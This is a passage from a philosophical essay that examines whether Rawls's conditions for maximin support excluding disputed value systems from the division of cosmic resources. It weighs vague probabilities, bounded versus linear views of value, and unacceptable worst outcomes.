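Some defenders of precise probabilities think reluctance to use them is only discomfort about committing to a number. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, replies that the problem with picking a number is arbitrariness, not difficulty. Others argue that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni answers that this argument judges the decisions by a standard that already assumes precise probabilities. That answer is less convincing for elections, where anyone can compare forecasts with results, but strong for moral theories, where there are no results to check.

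Ranges therefore seem a more honest way to state beliefs about moral views, and they are often enough to make a decision. If a sect wants to rearrange the stars to spell its founder's name, people might put the chance that it is right between zero and 1%, without being able to say where in that range it falls. The whole range is below 10%, the threshold in the base table, so expected value favours exclusion and maximin isn't needed. A view with a long tradition of careful defenders might have a range of 15% to 40%, which favours inclusion. The condition on probabilities holds only for systems whose range includes the threshold.

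### Possibilities nobody has foreseen

All of this assumes that people can at least list what might happen. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that they can't. Some possible outcomes have never occurred to anyone, and people have imagined others only in outline. For example, the phrase "relatively benevolent humans lock in their values" covers a vast number of worlds that differ greatly in value. The columns of the base table are just as coarse. "The system is abhorrent" could mean a galaxy full of torture chambers or one run by petty tyrants.

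DiGiovanni argues that not knowing whether a plan's unforeseen consequences are mostly good or mostly bad is no reason to think they cancel out. For example, someone who discovers a new danger in a plan may or may not have reason to expect the remaining undiscovered consequences to be mostly dangers too. That depends on how ideas come to people's attention, which varies with what they happen to read, whom they talk to and what they find interesting.

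Suppose we add a third column to the base table for everything nobody has thought of, and give it a 10% chance. The system has a 20% chance of being right and a 70% chance of being abhorrent, and exclusion is worth 10 in every column. If inclusion has a value of *v* in the new column, its expected value is 200 − 70 + 0.1*v*, or 130 + 0.1*v*, which is more than 10 only if *v* is above −1,200. People might be quite confident about the 20% and still not know whether to include the system, because they can't say anything useful about *v*.

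DiGiovanni concludes that impartial concern for all the consequences of our actions never justifies preferring one action to another. One objection is that ordinary decisions also have unforeseen consequences, yet nobody thinks we are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that we understand the relevant mechanisms much better in everyday life. This reply is plausible if we are predicting what a group will do over a billion years, but less so if we are predicting whether an enforcement method works, which people could investigate in familiar ways.

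Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't support caution. DiGiovanni recommends suspending judgment about the impartial good and thinks that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. Unawareness also undermines maximin, which requires the chooser to know the worst outcome of each option. Exclusion and inclusion might both have terrible consequences that nobody has imagined. Gardiner's demand for realism would let a chooser ignore these unforeseen outcomes, since nobody can show that a threat is credible without describing it. But that would leave the chooser with the original two columns and a range for *p*.

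### Deciding with a range

A cautious way to use a range is to calculate each option's expected value at every probability in it, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The expected value of exclusion is 10 whatever *p* is, and the expected value of inclusion is 1,100*p* − 100.

| Range for *p* | Inclusion at its lowest | Inclusion at its highest | Exclusion | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
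| 0% to 100% | −100 | 1,000 | 10 | Exclude |
| 5% to 30% | −45 | 230 | 10 | Exclude |
| 15% to 30% | 65 | 230 | 10 | Include |

Like maximin, this rule favours exclusion if people know nothing about *p*, or know only that it is between 5% and 30%. If they can raise the lower limit to 15%, the rule favours inclusion, even though *p* could still be anywhere from 15% to 30%, because inclusion is better even at 15%. Maximin would still favour exclusion.

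Sunstein recommends similar reasoning to regulators, which he calls breakeven analysis. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, the regulator should adopt it, even without knowing which figure in that range is most likely. The method fails only when the range includes the point where costs equal benefits. In the base table that point is 10%, so a range from 5% to 30% requires another rule. Comparing options by their lowest expected value is only one candidate.

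DiGiovanni prefers a rule under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the set. With a range of 15% to 30%, this rule also favours inclusion. With a range of 5% to 30%, it favours neither option, because exclusion has the higher expected value at 5% and inclusion does at 30%.

*Results* (Will Aldred and Toby Tremlett, 2026) reports on an essay competition that invited objections to DiGiovanni's argument. The winner, Elliott Thornley, pointed out that this rule can permit an option that isn't best at any probability in the set, and proposed ruling such options out. His proposal wouldn't settle the choice here, since exclusion is best at 5% and inclusion at 30%.

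Magnus Vinding objected that one outlying probability can overturn a verdict that all the others support. Suppose everyone accepts a range of 15% to 30%, then a single adviser persuades them that 9% is also reasonable. The lowest expected value of inclusion drops from 65 to −1. DiGiovanni's rule no longer favours inclusion, and choosing by the lowest expected value now favours exclusion.

Vinding suggested comparing the midpoints of the ranges instead. When *p* is between 5% and 30%, the midpoint for inclusion is 92.5, which is 82.5 more than the value of exclusion. Dividing that difference by half the width of inclusion's range, 137.5, gives a score of 0.6 in favour of inclusion. A score above 1 would mean that inclusion was better at every probability in the range. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, doubted that this would help in practice, because the limits of such ranges are hopelessly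 vague. The same doubt applies to the cautious rule, which favours exclusion if the lower limit is 9% and inclusion if it is 11%.

Even someone who knew nothing about *p* would need a reason to prefer maximin to other rules for choosing without probabilities. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate* (2021) lists four such rules: maximin, equal probabilities, minimax regret and Hurwicz's criterion. Minimax regret selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the base table, the largest possible regret is 990 units for exclusion and 110 for inclusion, so this rule favours inclusion. Hurwicz's criterion gives some weight to each option's best outcome and the rest to its worst. It favours inclusion if the best outcome gets more than 10% of the weight.

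Vague probabilities alone are no reason to care more about the worse end of the range than the better one, which fits the minor role that Rawls gave the condition in 2001. Someone who excludes a system because *p* is between 5% and 30% gives up a possible expected value of 230 to avoid a possible −45. That choice makes sense only if the gain matters little or the loss would be intolerable.

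## Whether gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little

In the base table, a chooser who excludes the disputed system is guaranteed 10 units but gives up the chance of 1,000. Rawls's condition on gains holds if the extra 990 units matter little. That depends on how value grows with resources, and on whether the chooser should care about good that doesn't count as good under their own values.

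### Wanting more than enough

Rawls thought that once his principles had secured a satisfactory minimum, the parties behind the veil might find "little reason for trying to do better". Brian Barry in 1973 and Allen Buchanan in 1980 objected that a rational person would still want more. Someone with a decent income can usually think of a use for a larger one, so some gains above a satisfactory minimum can still matter.

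Econlib's *Egalitarianism as Prudence* presents a version of this objection as a dilemma. Suppose a person's plan of life is like climbing one particular mountain, and the minimum is like a pair of climbing boots. Anything less than a pair is useless, and a second pair adds nothing. If one option guarantees the boots, the climber should take it whatever the probabilities, so maximin isn't needed to justify the choice. Suppose instead that people still want more money once they have enough, only less intensely. Then their chances of getting more matter, and maximin will sometimes mislead them because it ignores those chances.

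The base table shows the same thing. If nobody could want more than 10 units, the good outcome of inclusion is also worth 10, so inclusion risks a loss of 110 for no possible gain, and any sensible rule favours exclusion. If the good outcome is worth slightly more, say 11, inclusion has the higher expected value only when *p*, the probability that the system is right, is above 110/111, or about 99.1%. So when gains matter very little, expected value and maximin nearly always agree, and the chooser needs to know only that the system has at least a 1% chance of being abhorrent.

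Hubin (1980), in *Minimizing Maximin*, reached a similar result by reworking Rawls's table of three decisions. The best results of the three are 12, 14 and 8 (in hundreds of dollars), and only the third decision avoids a possible loss. If money above 5 is nearly worthless to the chooser, those best results might be worth only 5.7, 5.9 and 5.3, while the possible losses of 7 and 8 count as much as before. The third decision is then almost as good as the others in two circumstances and far better in the remaining one. Hubin called such a decision "quasi-dominant" and thought it reasonable to choose, provided that the circumstance in which it does far better has more than a negligible probability.

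This argument needs more than ordinary diminishing returns. Hubin pointed out that each extra amount must be worth at least as much as all later amounts put together, since otherwise a long series of small gains could add up to a large one. He thought this absurd for money. Most Americans are well above any reasonable minimum, yet they regard a raise of $5,000 as significantly better than one of $500. There may be some level of wealth above which further gains are trivial, but it would be higher for someone who wants to win the America's Cup than for a scholar, and no society could promise it to everyone. If we lower the minimum to a level a society can guarantee, people still want more.

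Kaufman (2013), in *A Satisfactory Minimum Conception of Justice*, replied that critics have misidentified the minimum. He argued that it is neither a particular level of "primary goods" (Rawls's term for things such as income and opportunities that people want whatever else they want) nor a result of the principle that inequalities of wealth must benefit the worst off. Rawls's text gives this reply some support. He described the minimum as something his principles secure together, with the basic liberties ranked first, and he thought the argument practically decisive if liberty has that priority. In the preface to the revised edition, he also conceded that his case for the principle about wealth would probably never be as strong as his case for the liberties.

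This is a good defence of the condition where liberty is at stake, because people can want more money and still think it unimportant compared with their freedom of conscience. It helps much less when the thing being shared is galaxies. A movement that received no share of the other stars might keap all its liberties on Earth, and its members might live as well as anybody else. But its exclusion would still mean losing the good that could have existed elsewhere, perhaps in the lives of trillions of people, and the freedom of those who stayed at home doesn't make that loss small.

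### Experiments with a veil of ignorance

Experiments offer some evidence on whether people stop wanting more once they have a guaranteed minimum. In *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987) put people in conditions resembling the original position, with a veil of ignorance and an agenda and choice rule modelled on Rawls's constraints. They tested his predictions that people would agree unanimously on a principle of justice and would choose to make the worst-off person as well off as possible.

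Angry Bear's *Rawls Part III* (2003), a blog post, counts the principles chosen by 83 groups in experiments of this kind. Ten groups chose the highest average payoff, one chose the highest minimum, and the other 72 chose something in between, giving up part of the lowest payoff to raise the average. Students in India made similar compromises, accepting a lower average to raise the lowest income, though not nearly to the extent that Rawls argued for.

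These groups evidently did care about gains above the highest minimum available to them, though they may still have wanted some kind of minimum. The philosopher R. M. Hare proposed a principle that guarantees everyone a satisfactory minimum and then maximises utility above it. Hubin thought Rawls's argument gave no reason to prefer maximin to this principle. According to course notes from Pomona College, Jeremy Waldron similarly objected that if the alternative to Rawls's principles is utilitarianism with a guaranteed social minimum, fear of ending up a loser no longer favours Rawls's principles, and people can gain a lot above the minimum.

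A more recent set of experiments, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023), seems at first to favour Rawls. Participants chose a principle for an AI assistant that would help a group. According to Google DeepMind (2023), where several of the researchers worked, the players harvested trees in either a dense field or a sparse one, where the work was harder. Half of the participants chose without knowing which field would be theirs. PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023) describes the two principles as helping the worst-off players and making the total benefit as large as possible.

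Across five studies with 2,508 participants, people behind the veil chose to help the worst off more often than people who knew their position, and were more likely to endorse that choice on reflection. But they could not choose a compromise, as the groups in the earlier experiments could. Weidinger and colleagues traced the effect to concern for fairness rather than attitudes to risk. Someone can want the assistant to help a player in a poor field without being cautious or thinking that a larger harvest would be worth little.

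These experiments are weak evidence about cosmic stakes. The participants were dividing modest payments or harvests in a game, and a bad choice could neither ruin them nor bind their descendants. They also agreed about what counted as doing well, because more trees or more money was better for everyone. People who disagree about the value of a galaxy full of shrines have no such common measure. The earlier experiments do count against the idea that people in general stop caring about further gains once they are safe, but those experiments guaranteed a sum of money rather than a decent life.

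### Rawls's series of tables

Rawls conceded that maximin eventually becomes irrational in the series of tables where one option yields 0 or *n* and the other yields 1/*n* or 1. When this happens depends on the odds. If *q* is the probability of the favourable circumstance, the first option has the higher expected value when *q* is above 1/(*n*² − *n* + 1). This threshold is one in three when *n* is 2, about 1.1% when *n* is 10, and about one in a trillion when *n* is a million.

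We can do the same to the base table by raising the value of rightful inclusion from 1,000 to *n*. Inclusion then has the higher expected value when *p* is above 110/(*n* + 100), which is 10% in the original table and about 0.011% when *n* is a million. The threshold falls more slowly than in Rawls's series because the guaranteed amount in his tables shrinks towards nothing as *n* grows, whereas in the base table it stays at 10 and the possible loss stays at 110. A large *n* is therefore a weaker objection to exclusion than to maximin in Rawls's example. It is still an objection, because when *n* is a million, someone who thought the system had a 1% chance of being right would give up about 9,900 units of expected value by excluding it.

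Rawls introduced the series because justice raises a parallel problem. If only the worst off count, whether the rich may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the poor gain or lose a penny. He answers that such cases do not arise for societies, partly because social justice is not a matter of "allocating ad libitum various amounts of something" among given individuals. People produce wealth by working together under institutions, and the larger rewards that his principles permit presumably cover the cost of training or meet some need of the organisation.

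Dividing the cosmos is much closer to the problem Rawls set aside. Galaxies exist without anyone being trained or paid to produce them, and in principle people could assign them in almost any combination. One group might get a single galaxy and another a billion, without the second group's share benefiting the first.

A defender of Rawls might answer that such a choice is outside his subject. Rawls wrote that a moral theory meant to hold in every possible world would be an "ethics of creation", concerned with how an all-powerful deity might choose among worlds, and that this seems beyond human understanding. He thought a choice is well defined only if natural laws and other constraints limit the alternatives. But natural laws do limit the cosmic choice. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill, puts the number of galaxies that people could affect at 20 billion. If the guaranteed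 minimum were an ideal society spread over the Milky Way, and value were proportional to resources, the best possible future would be 20 billion times better. This limit on *n* is far above the point at which maximin becomes unreasonable.

Someone choosing about galaxies therefore can't borrow Rawls's answer. They would need to show instead that value does not grow in proportion to resources.

### Bounded and linear views

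Let *x* be the number of galaxies that people use well. On a simple bounded view, total value is *V* = 1 − *e*^(−*x*), where *e* is about 2.718 and the maximum is 1. One galaxy yields 63% of the maximum, two yield 86% and ten yield 99.995%. On a linear view, ten galaxies out of a billion yield a hundred-millionth of the maximum.

The bounded view passes Hubin's test. The first galaxy adds 0.63 and all later ones together add 0.37, while the second adds 0.23 and all later ones together add 0.14. A view with diminishing returns but no ceiling can easily fail the test. For example, if value grew with the square root of resources, each galaxy would add less than the one before, but a billion galaxies would still be worth 10,000 times as much as ten.

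The ceiling also has to be low. If the formula instead had value level off only after hundreds of millions of galaxies, ten galaxies would be worth almost nothing compared with a billion. But as MacAskill and Assadi note in *Beyond Existential Risk*, if the ceiling were so low that the world had nearly reached it already, the size of the future would no longer be a strong reason to protect it.

Even if the ceiling is low, exclusion could lose a lot of value, because it gives the disputed system no galaxies at all. The loss depends on how close the world gets to the ceiling through other people's use of the galaxies. Suppose the disputed system is right and there are a billion galaxies. By its standards, a galaxy used for other values might be worth a tenth as much as one used for its own, or nothing. The table gives the percentage of the maximum value that the world would reach.

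| If the disputed system is right and its view is | System gets nothing | System gets ten galaxies | System gets all the galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bounded, and others' galaxies are worth a tenth** | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| **Bounded, and others' galaxies are worth nothing** | 0 | 99.995 | about 100 |
| **Linear, and others' galaxies are worth a tenth** | 10 | 10.0000009 | 100 |
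| **Linear, and others' galaxies are worth nothing** | 0 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The condition on gains clearly holds in the first row, where other people create more than enough of something the disputed system also values. It fails badly in the second row. The view there is just as bounded, but excluding the system loses everything it values, and giving it ten galaxies would have saved nearly all of that. A system that a small share would satisfy is therefore a poor candidate for exclusion, unless other people would give it most of what it wants anyway.

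In the linear rows, ten galaxies add only a tiny percentage. That gain can still matter a lot to someone with a linear view, who cares about how much good there is, not what fraction of the maximum it makes up. Ten galaxies could hold trillions of times as many people as have ever lived, so the gain could be larger than everything anyone has achieved so far.

### How much better than utopia a future could be

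The case that gains above the guaranteed minimum matter little rests mainly on intuition. *Beyond Existential Risk* supports it with MacAskill and Assadi's refusal to risk a very happy future, which they call common-sense utopia, for a 0.1% chance of a better one. Their utopia is appealing because people can join whichever cultures they like, science keeps advancing, bargaining has replaced war, and the Earth is a natural paradise.

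The intuition isn't enough to satisfy Rawls's condition, though. Forethought uses such gambles to define how much better one future is than another. One future is more than twice as good as a second if a 50% chance of it, with extinction otherwise, is better than the second for certain. By this definition, turning down a 0.1% chance of the best future implies only that the best future is at most a thousand times as good as the utopia. The table gives the corresponding result for other gambles.

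| Highest chance of the best future that a person turns down, with extinction otherwise | Most that the best future could add |
|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 999 times the value of the utopia |
| **50%** | the value of one more utopia |
| **99%** | about 1% of the value of the utopia |

In the base table, rightful inclusion is worth 1,000 and exclusion is worth 10. If the 10 stands for the common-sense utopia, the 1,000 is well within the limit implied by the intuition, and so is 10,000. We could say that gains above the utopia matter little only if the chooser would refuse something like the 99% gamble, which means thinking that even the best possible future isn't worth a 1% risk of painless extinction.

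Many people would probably refuse that gamble, but not necessarily because they think the utopia is nearly as good as a future can be. Forethought points out that someone may consider an outcome more valuable but still think it wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people. In informal polls by MacAskill and Assadi, people were generally unwilling to take a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best experiences. Their refusal might show that such a life is less than twice as good as theirs, or only that they don't want to die.

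People may also be bad at imagining how good things could be. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that evolution made it much easier for humans to feel terrible pain than great joy, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of minds might have joys as intense as our worst pains. If so, our reluctance to gamble is weak evidence about the value of the best futures, even if it is good evidence about the value of those we can picture.

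### Doubts about a ceiling on value

Bounded views, which put a ceiling on value, have odd consequences even for people who share the intuition behind them. Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, distinguish additive views, on which the value of a world is the sum of what each part contributes, from non-additive ones. Bounded views are non-additive, so the value of adding one happy galaxy depends on what exists elsewhere. Whether to include the shrine-builders might then depend on how many happy aliens there are, or on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that such facts should affect what we ought to do today.

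They add that a large population elsewhere could make a bounded view behave like a linear one, because a short enough stretch of a curve is nearly straight. For example, on one bounded view, value is *x*/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the number of galaxies used well. If nothing else exists, ten galaxies achieve 91% of the upper bound. If aliens have already used a trillion galaxies well, ten more add only about a hundred-millionth of the value that a billion more would add, which is also the ratio on the linear view.

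The result depends on the shape of the curve as well as on the aliens. With the earlier formula, 1 − *e*^(−*x*), ten more galaxies would still provide 99.995% of the remaining possible gain, but that gain would be so small that nothing anyone did with a galaxy could add noticeable value. Gains would then matter little because the aliens had already made our successes unimportant, which hardly supports caution.

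A bounded view can avoid both problems by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. Forethought objects that such a view can favour an option even when another is at least as likely to reach every level of overall goodness and more likely to reach some. People attached to the common-sense intuition may accept this implication, but they also have to decide how to treat futures that contain suffering.

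MacAskill and Assadi argue that there is no corresponding limit on how bad a future can be. They imagine a solar system full of beings who live very long lives in agony. Someone could build a device that would either end those lives painlessly or make the population ten times as large. If having ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, the device is worth building only if its chance of enlarging the population is below 10%. That threshold seems roughly right, but most people would not think a utopia ten times as large was ten times as good.

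If there is a low limit to how good a future can be but no limit to how bad, the gain forgone by excluding a group is trivial beside the harm it might do. There are about 10^22 star systems within reach. If a utopia around one star is already close to the upper limit, the worst possible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance that a group would bring about the worst future would then outweigh any good the group could do, and maximizing expected value would favour exclusion as firmly as maximin does. MacAskill and Assadi observe that, on the same view, human survival has negative expected value if the chance of the worst future is more than about one in 10^22, so promoting extinction might be among the best things to do. Few defenders of exclusion would welcome that conclusion.

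### Adding up good and bad

As with threats, much depends on whether a bounded view combines good and bad into one total, which Forethought calls joint aggregation, or values them separately. The table again uses *V* = 1 − *e*^(−*x*) and assumes that a bad galaxy contains as much bad as a good one contains good.

| Future | Joint | Separate, with limits on both | Separate, with a limit only on good |
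|---|---|---|---|
| **100 good galaxies** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **100 good, 1 bad** | 1 | 0.37 | 0 |
| **100 good, 5 bad** | 1 | 0.007 | −4 |
| **A billion good, 5 bad** | 1 | 0.007 | −4 |

On the joint view, gains above a good minimum matter little, but so do five galaxies of misery. The condition on gains holds, but the harm that was supposed to justify exclusion barely affects the total. This is hard to believe, and Forethought describes an even stranger consequence. If good and bad exactly balance across millions of galaxies, the future is no better than extinction, but adding a single utopia around one star could make it nearly as good as possible.

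A view that adds up good and bad separately, and limits only the good, supports the case for exclusion much better, because each cruel galaxy subtracts a full unit. Forethought considers this perhaps the least implausible kind of bounded view, although it makes an excellent future very difficult to achieve. Suppose a utopia around one star is worth half of the maximum, and good and bad count equally. Then one star system of misery among 10^22 happy ones would remove half of the value.

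But removing misery is also a gain on this view. If the other groups would fill five galaxies with suffering, and those who hold the disputed system would bargain with their share to end it, including them raises the total from −4 to 1. So Rawls's condition that gains above the minimum matter little holds for groups that would only add happiness, but not for groups that would reduce the harm others do.

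Forethought concludes that most plausible views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best. Linear views are fussy because nearly all resources must go to the best use, and views that count bad separately are fussy because almost any bad leaves a future far short of the best. A very good future is easy to reach only on joint views that put a low ceiling on humanity's contribution. If this is right, the guaranteed minimum is probably far below the best on most views, and the condition that gains above it matter little usually fails. The conclusion depends on finding some strange consequences harder to accept than others, so people who can't believe that a trillion utopias are vastly better than one may reasonably disagree.

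MacAskill has since proposed his own bounded view, which came out of joint work with Tarsney, in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). On this view, the value of a life depends on how well it goes and on how many similar lives already exist. Near-duplicates add less and less value, so a world is better if its happiness is spread over many kinds of life. Total achievable value has a ceiling, which *The Saturation View* says is enough to avoid fanaticism.

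A ceiling of this kind gives a new reason to include disputed value systems. As a simplified example, suppose there are 100 worthwhile kinds of life, each worth up to 1 unit and each following the formula above. Other groups have filled the universe with 60 kinds, so the world is worth about 60 units. Giving those groups 50 more galaxies would add almost nothing. A disputed system that used the same galaxies to create five new worthwhile kinds, with ten galaxies for each, would add almost 5 units. If it would only create more of what already exists, excluding it loses almost nothing. The strangeness that makes people want to exclude a value system might also make its contribution hard to replace.

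### Whose concern counts

Rawls stated the condition in terms of what "the person choosing" cares about. Taken literally, it could hold for one chooser and fail for another facing the same options. Someone certain that the shrine-builders are mistaken loses nothing they value by excluding them. This chooser sees no chance of 1,000 units, because that outcome occurs only if the shrine-builders' system is right.

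A chooser who is certain that the system is wrong has no reason to care about the gain, so the condition on gains holds. But that chooser has put *p* at zero, which is a usable probability, so the condition on probabilities fails and they don't need maximin. A morally uncertain chooser has no usable probability, but the same uncertainty gives them a reason to care about the gain, because the forgone good might be real.

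The two conditions can still both hold. A chooser might be unsure which of several views is right but know that all of them are bounded and that exclusion satisfies them all. Or they might be sure that shrines are worthless and unsure only whether the builders would be cruel. In the second case, inclusion can't turn out better than exclusion and could turn out much worse, so the chooser can again exclude without relying on maximin.

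Some people may also be uncertain about what is good without caring about the answer. Forethought distinguishes wanting to do particular things one believes are good, such as helping the poor, from wanting to do whatever is in fact best. Alice may want to help the poor and be unwilling to change her aims even if she learned that something else was better. For her, the good that an unfamiliar value system might create is not a gain, however likely the system is to be right. If she also wants to do what is best, she has to count that good as a gain.

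Alice's indifference would be a reasonable basis for spending her own savings but a poor one for dividing the universe, because that decision affects everyone who will ever live. If some of those people turn out to need what the permanently excluded values would have promoted, she can't justify the exclusion to them by saying that she never cared about it.

The condition seems more plausible for individuals than for the cosmos, and an idea from economics helps explain why. MacAskill and Assadi consider people whose self-interested wants level off while their moral aims keep growing with resources. Suppose a woman owns a billion galaxies, the value to her of using *x* of them for herself is 100 × (1 − *e*^(−*x*)), and each galaxy she devotes to her moral aims is worth 1 unit to her. She will use galaxies for herself until the value of using slightly more, 100*e*^(−*x*) per galaxy, falls to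 1. This happens at about 4.6 galaxies, and she devotes the rest to her moral aims.

Gains above five galaxies would add almost nothing to a person's comfort, but her moral aims could give her a use for all the rest. Rawls's condition that gains above the minimum matter little therefore fits wants like comfort, while a decision about which value systems to include mostly concerns moral aims. There are exceptions, since some people might want to collect galaxies without limit, and some moral aims are modest enough for one planet to satisfy.

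Wanting something without limit does not make it valuable, however. MacAskill and Assadi note that people with unlimited moral aims might use their resources to build endless temples to a favoured god instead of doing good. The size of the builders' ambitions therefore doesn't show how much the world would lose by excluding them. A morally uncertain chooser should count the good that the temples would do if the builders were right, weighted by how likely that is. A chooser behind a veil that hides their own values, as in the example of the hundred systems, has to count the builders' disappointment even if the builders are wrong.

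### Comparing value across theories

A chooser who is unsure whether value has a ceiling needs a way to put bounded and linear views on one scale. Suppose they give each view a 50% probability, and exclusion guarantees ten well-used galaxies out of a billion. One method treats the difference in value between extinction and the best future as equal on both views. Another treats the value of the first galaxy as equal on both. In the table, the amount held equal is 1 unit for each method.

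| What both views agree on | Ten galaxies | A billion galaxies | Share of the maximum that ten galaxies achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The value of the best future** | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| **The value of the first galaxy** | 5.8 | 500 million | about one part in 86 million |

If the two views are scaled to agree about the value of the best future, the gain above the guaranteed minimum is as large as the minimum itself. If they are scaled to agree about the value of the first galaxy, the gain is overwhelmingly larger. Being nearly sure that value has a ceiling makes the gain small only under the first method. Suppose the chooser gives the bounded view 99%. Under the first method, ten galaxies then achieve 99% of the maximum, so the condition on gains more or less holds. Under the second, they still achieve only about one part in six million, because the chooser gives 1% to the linear view, which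 puts the possible value at a billion units.

Forethought uses an example with two options and three equally likely views to show how much the method can matter. The cautious option has a 90% chance of producing the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The bolder option has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future. On one view, value has no ceiling and the utopia is worth 0.0001 times as much as the best future. On the other two, value has a ceiling and the utopia is worth 0.8 times as much as the best future. One of these two also sets no limit on how bad a future can be, and on that view the worst future is worth −10,000.

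If the best future is worth 1 and extinction 0 on all three views, the cautious option scores about 0.53 and the bold one about −333. A second method adjusts the scales so that no view has higher stakes in general than any other. The options then score nearly the same, with the cautious one slightly ahead. The bold option is much better under a third method, which compares the views two at a time using kinds of outcome that seem to have the same value on both.

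A good argument against assuming that all views agree on the value of the best future comes from the history of astronomy. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe people might affect was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. On a linear view, this made the best future a billion times better. Keeping that future's value fixed at 1 would have meant dividing the linear view's value for every familiar outcome by a billion. As Forethought remarks, it seems absurd that an unbounded view should lose nearly all its influence over ordinary decisions because the universe turned out to be large.

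So the method that best supports the condition on gains is also one of the least plausible. The rival methods generally give the linear view higher stakes, and some let a small credence in it outweigh everything else, which brings back the problem of fanaticism. MacAskill and Assadi report no consensus on the right method, or even on whether comparing stakes across views is meaningful. If it isn't, a chooser who gives real credence to a linear view can't say that the forgone gain is small overall, only that it is small on the bounded views and enormous on the linear one.

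## Whether any option has an acceptable worst outcome

A chooser can reasonably care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum only if that minimum is tolerable. In the base table, exclusion guarantees 10 units, a moderately good future, while inclusion risks −100. This is the contrast Rawls had in mind between a safe option and a dangerous one. That contrast depends on exclusion still yielding 10 when the disputed system is right, and people who think exclusion can go badly wrong will reject that number.

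### Why maximin needs a safe option

Rawls's condition on unacceptable outcomes concerns the options that maximin rejects, so on its own it could hold even if every option might end in disaster. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore takes Gardiner's conditions to imply that the minimum that maximin guarantees must be acceptable too, and Rawls made this requirement explicit in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that maximin should select an option "we can live with".

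Rawls thought his principles of justice met this standard, but he accepted that people sometimes can't avoid risking their basic freedoms. His argument for maximin doesn't cover those situations.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that shows how maximin works without a safe option. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. Adding iron acetate might save it, but would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5.

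| | Only the iron would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Add iron** | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| **Do nothing** | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17, and Hansson considers this the precautionary choice. But the lake may die under either option, and doing nothing guarantees only that the animals won't be sick as well. Anyone who mainly wants to save the lake will ask how likely the iron is to work. Adding it has the higher expected value if that chance is above about 42%.

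An unacceptable minimum also undermines Rawls's condition that the chooser care little about gains above that minimum. Someone guaranteed only a dead lake has good reason to care about better outcomes, which include a living lake.

Climate policy raises the same problem. The philosopher Henry Shue argues that rapid cuts in emissions would have acceptable consequences, whereas slow cuts might end civilisation. Steigleder and colleagues doubt that rapid cuts are safe. Fertiliser made with natural gas helps feed much of the world, and a poor country that gives up coal too early may be unable to meet its people's energy needs. They argue that people may need some delay to avoid a competing catastrophe. Exclusion, like Shue's rapid cuts, may look safe mainly because people have been thinking about a different danger.

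### When exclusion locks in a grave wrong

Suppose most groups plan to fill their planets with wild nature, including predators and parasites. A reform movement thinks this would be a moral disaster, because most of the animals would have short, painful lives. The reformers want a share of the galaxies where they can redesign animals not to suffer. Critics find the plan abhorrent and expect it to produce crippled animals in constant pain.

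If the reformers are right and receive nothing, the wild animals suffer on every settled planet, and lock-in makes the practice permanent. Excluding the reformers would then lead to a bad future instead of a moderately good one. How bad is debatable, so the table gives two versions.

| | The system is abhorrent | The system is right | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exclude, if the practice is a very grave wrong** | 10 | −200 | −200 |
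| **Exclude, if it is a lesser wrong** | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| **Include** | −100 | 1,000 | −100 |

The figure of 1,000 holds only if a share would let the reformers end the practice elsewhere too, perhaps by paying other groups to change their plans. If they couldn't, giving them a share would still leave most of the wild animals suffering.

Maximin favours inclusion if wrongful exclusion is worth −200, because inclusion's worst outcome is only −100, but it favours exclusion again if wrongful exclusion is worth −50. The verdict changes at −100, so a chooser who values wrongful exclusion at −101 includes the reformers and one who values it at −99 excludes them. Expected value is much less sensitive to this number. Inclusion has the higher expected value when *p*, the probability that the system is right, is above 10% in the base table, about 9.5% if wrongful exclusion is worth −50, and about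 8.4% if it is worth −200.

In both versions, maximin only ranks two unacceptable outcomes. If it selects inclusion, the guaranteed minimum is −100, which here means galaxies of crippled animals. Rawls did not defend the rule for a case like this.

A defender of maximin might answer that people who face two disasters still have to choose, and that the smaller one is better. That would be a good answer if both disasters were certain, but one can be far more likely than the other. Suppose *p* is 1% and wrongful exclusion is worth −200. Inclusion then has a 99% chance of yielding −100 and an expected value of −89, while exclusion has a 1% chance of yielding −200 and an expected value of 7.9. Choosing inclusion, as maximin requires, means accepting an almost certain disaster to avoid a very unlikely one that is twice as bad.

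Rawls also wanted an acceptable minimum because the parties in the original position make an agreement, and people can agree in good faith only if they expect to be able to keep their word however things turn out. He thought that if no option met this standard, the original position would not be a well-posed problem. Reformers who believed that animals were in agony on a billion planets could hardly honour an agreement to leave them there, and their critics could hardly honour one that let the reformers breed animals in constant pain.

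The reformers are only one example of how exclusion can go wrong. After one group is excluded, the others could still do harm, possibly in ways no one foresaw.

### How plausible a feared outcome must be

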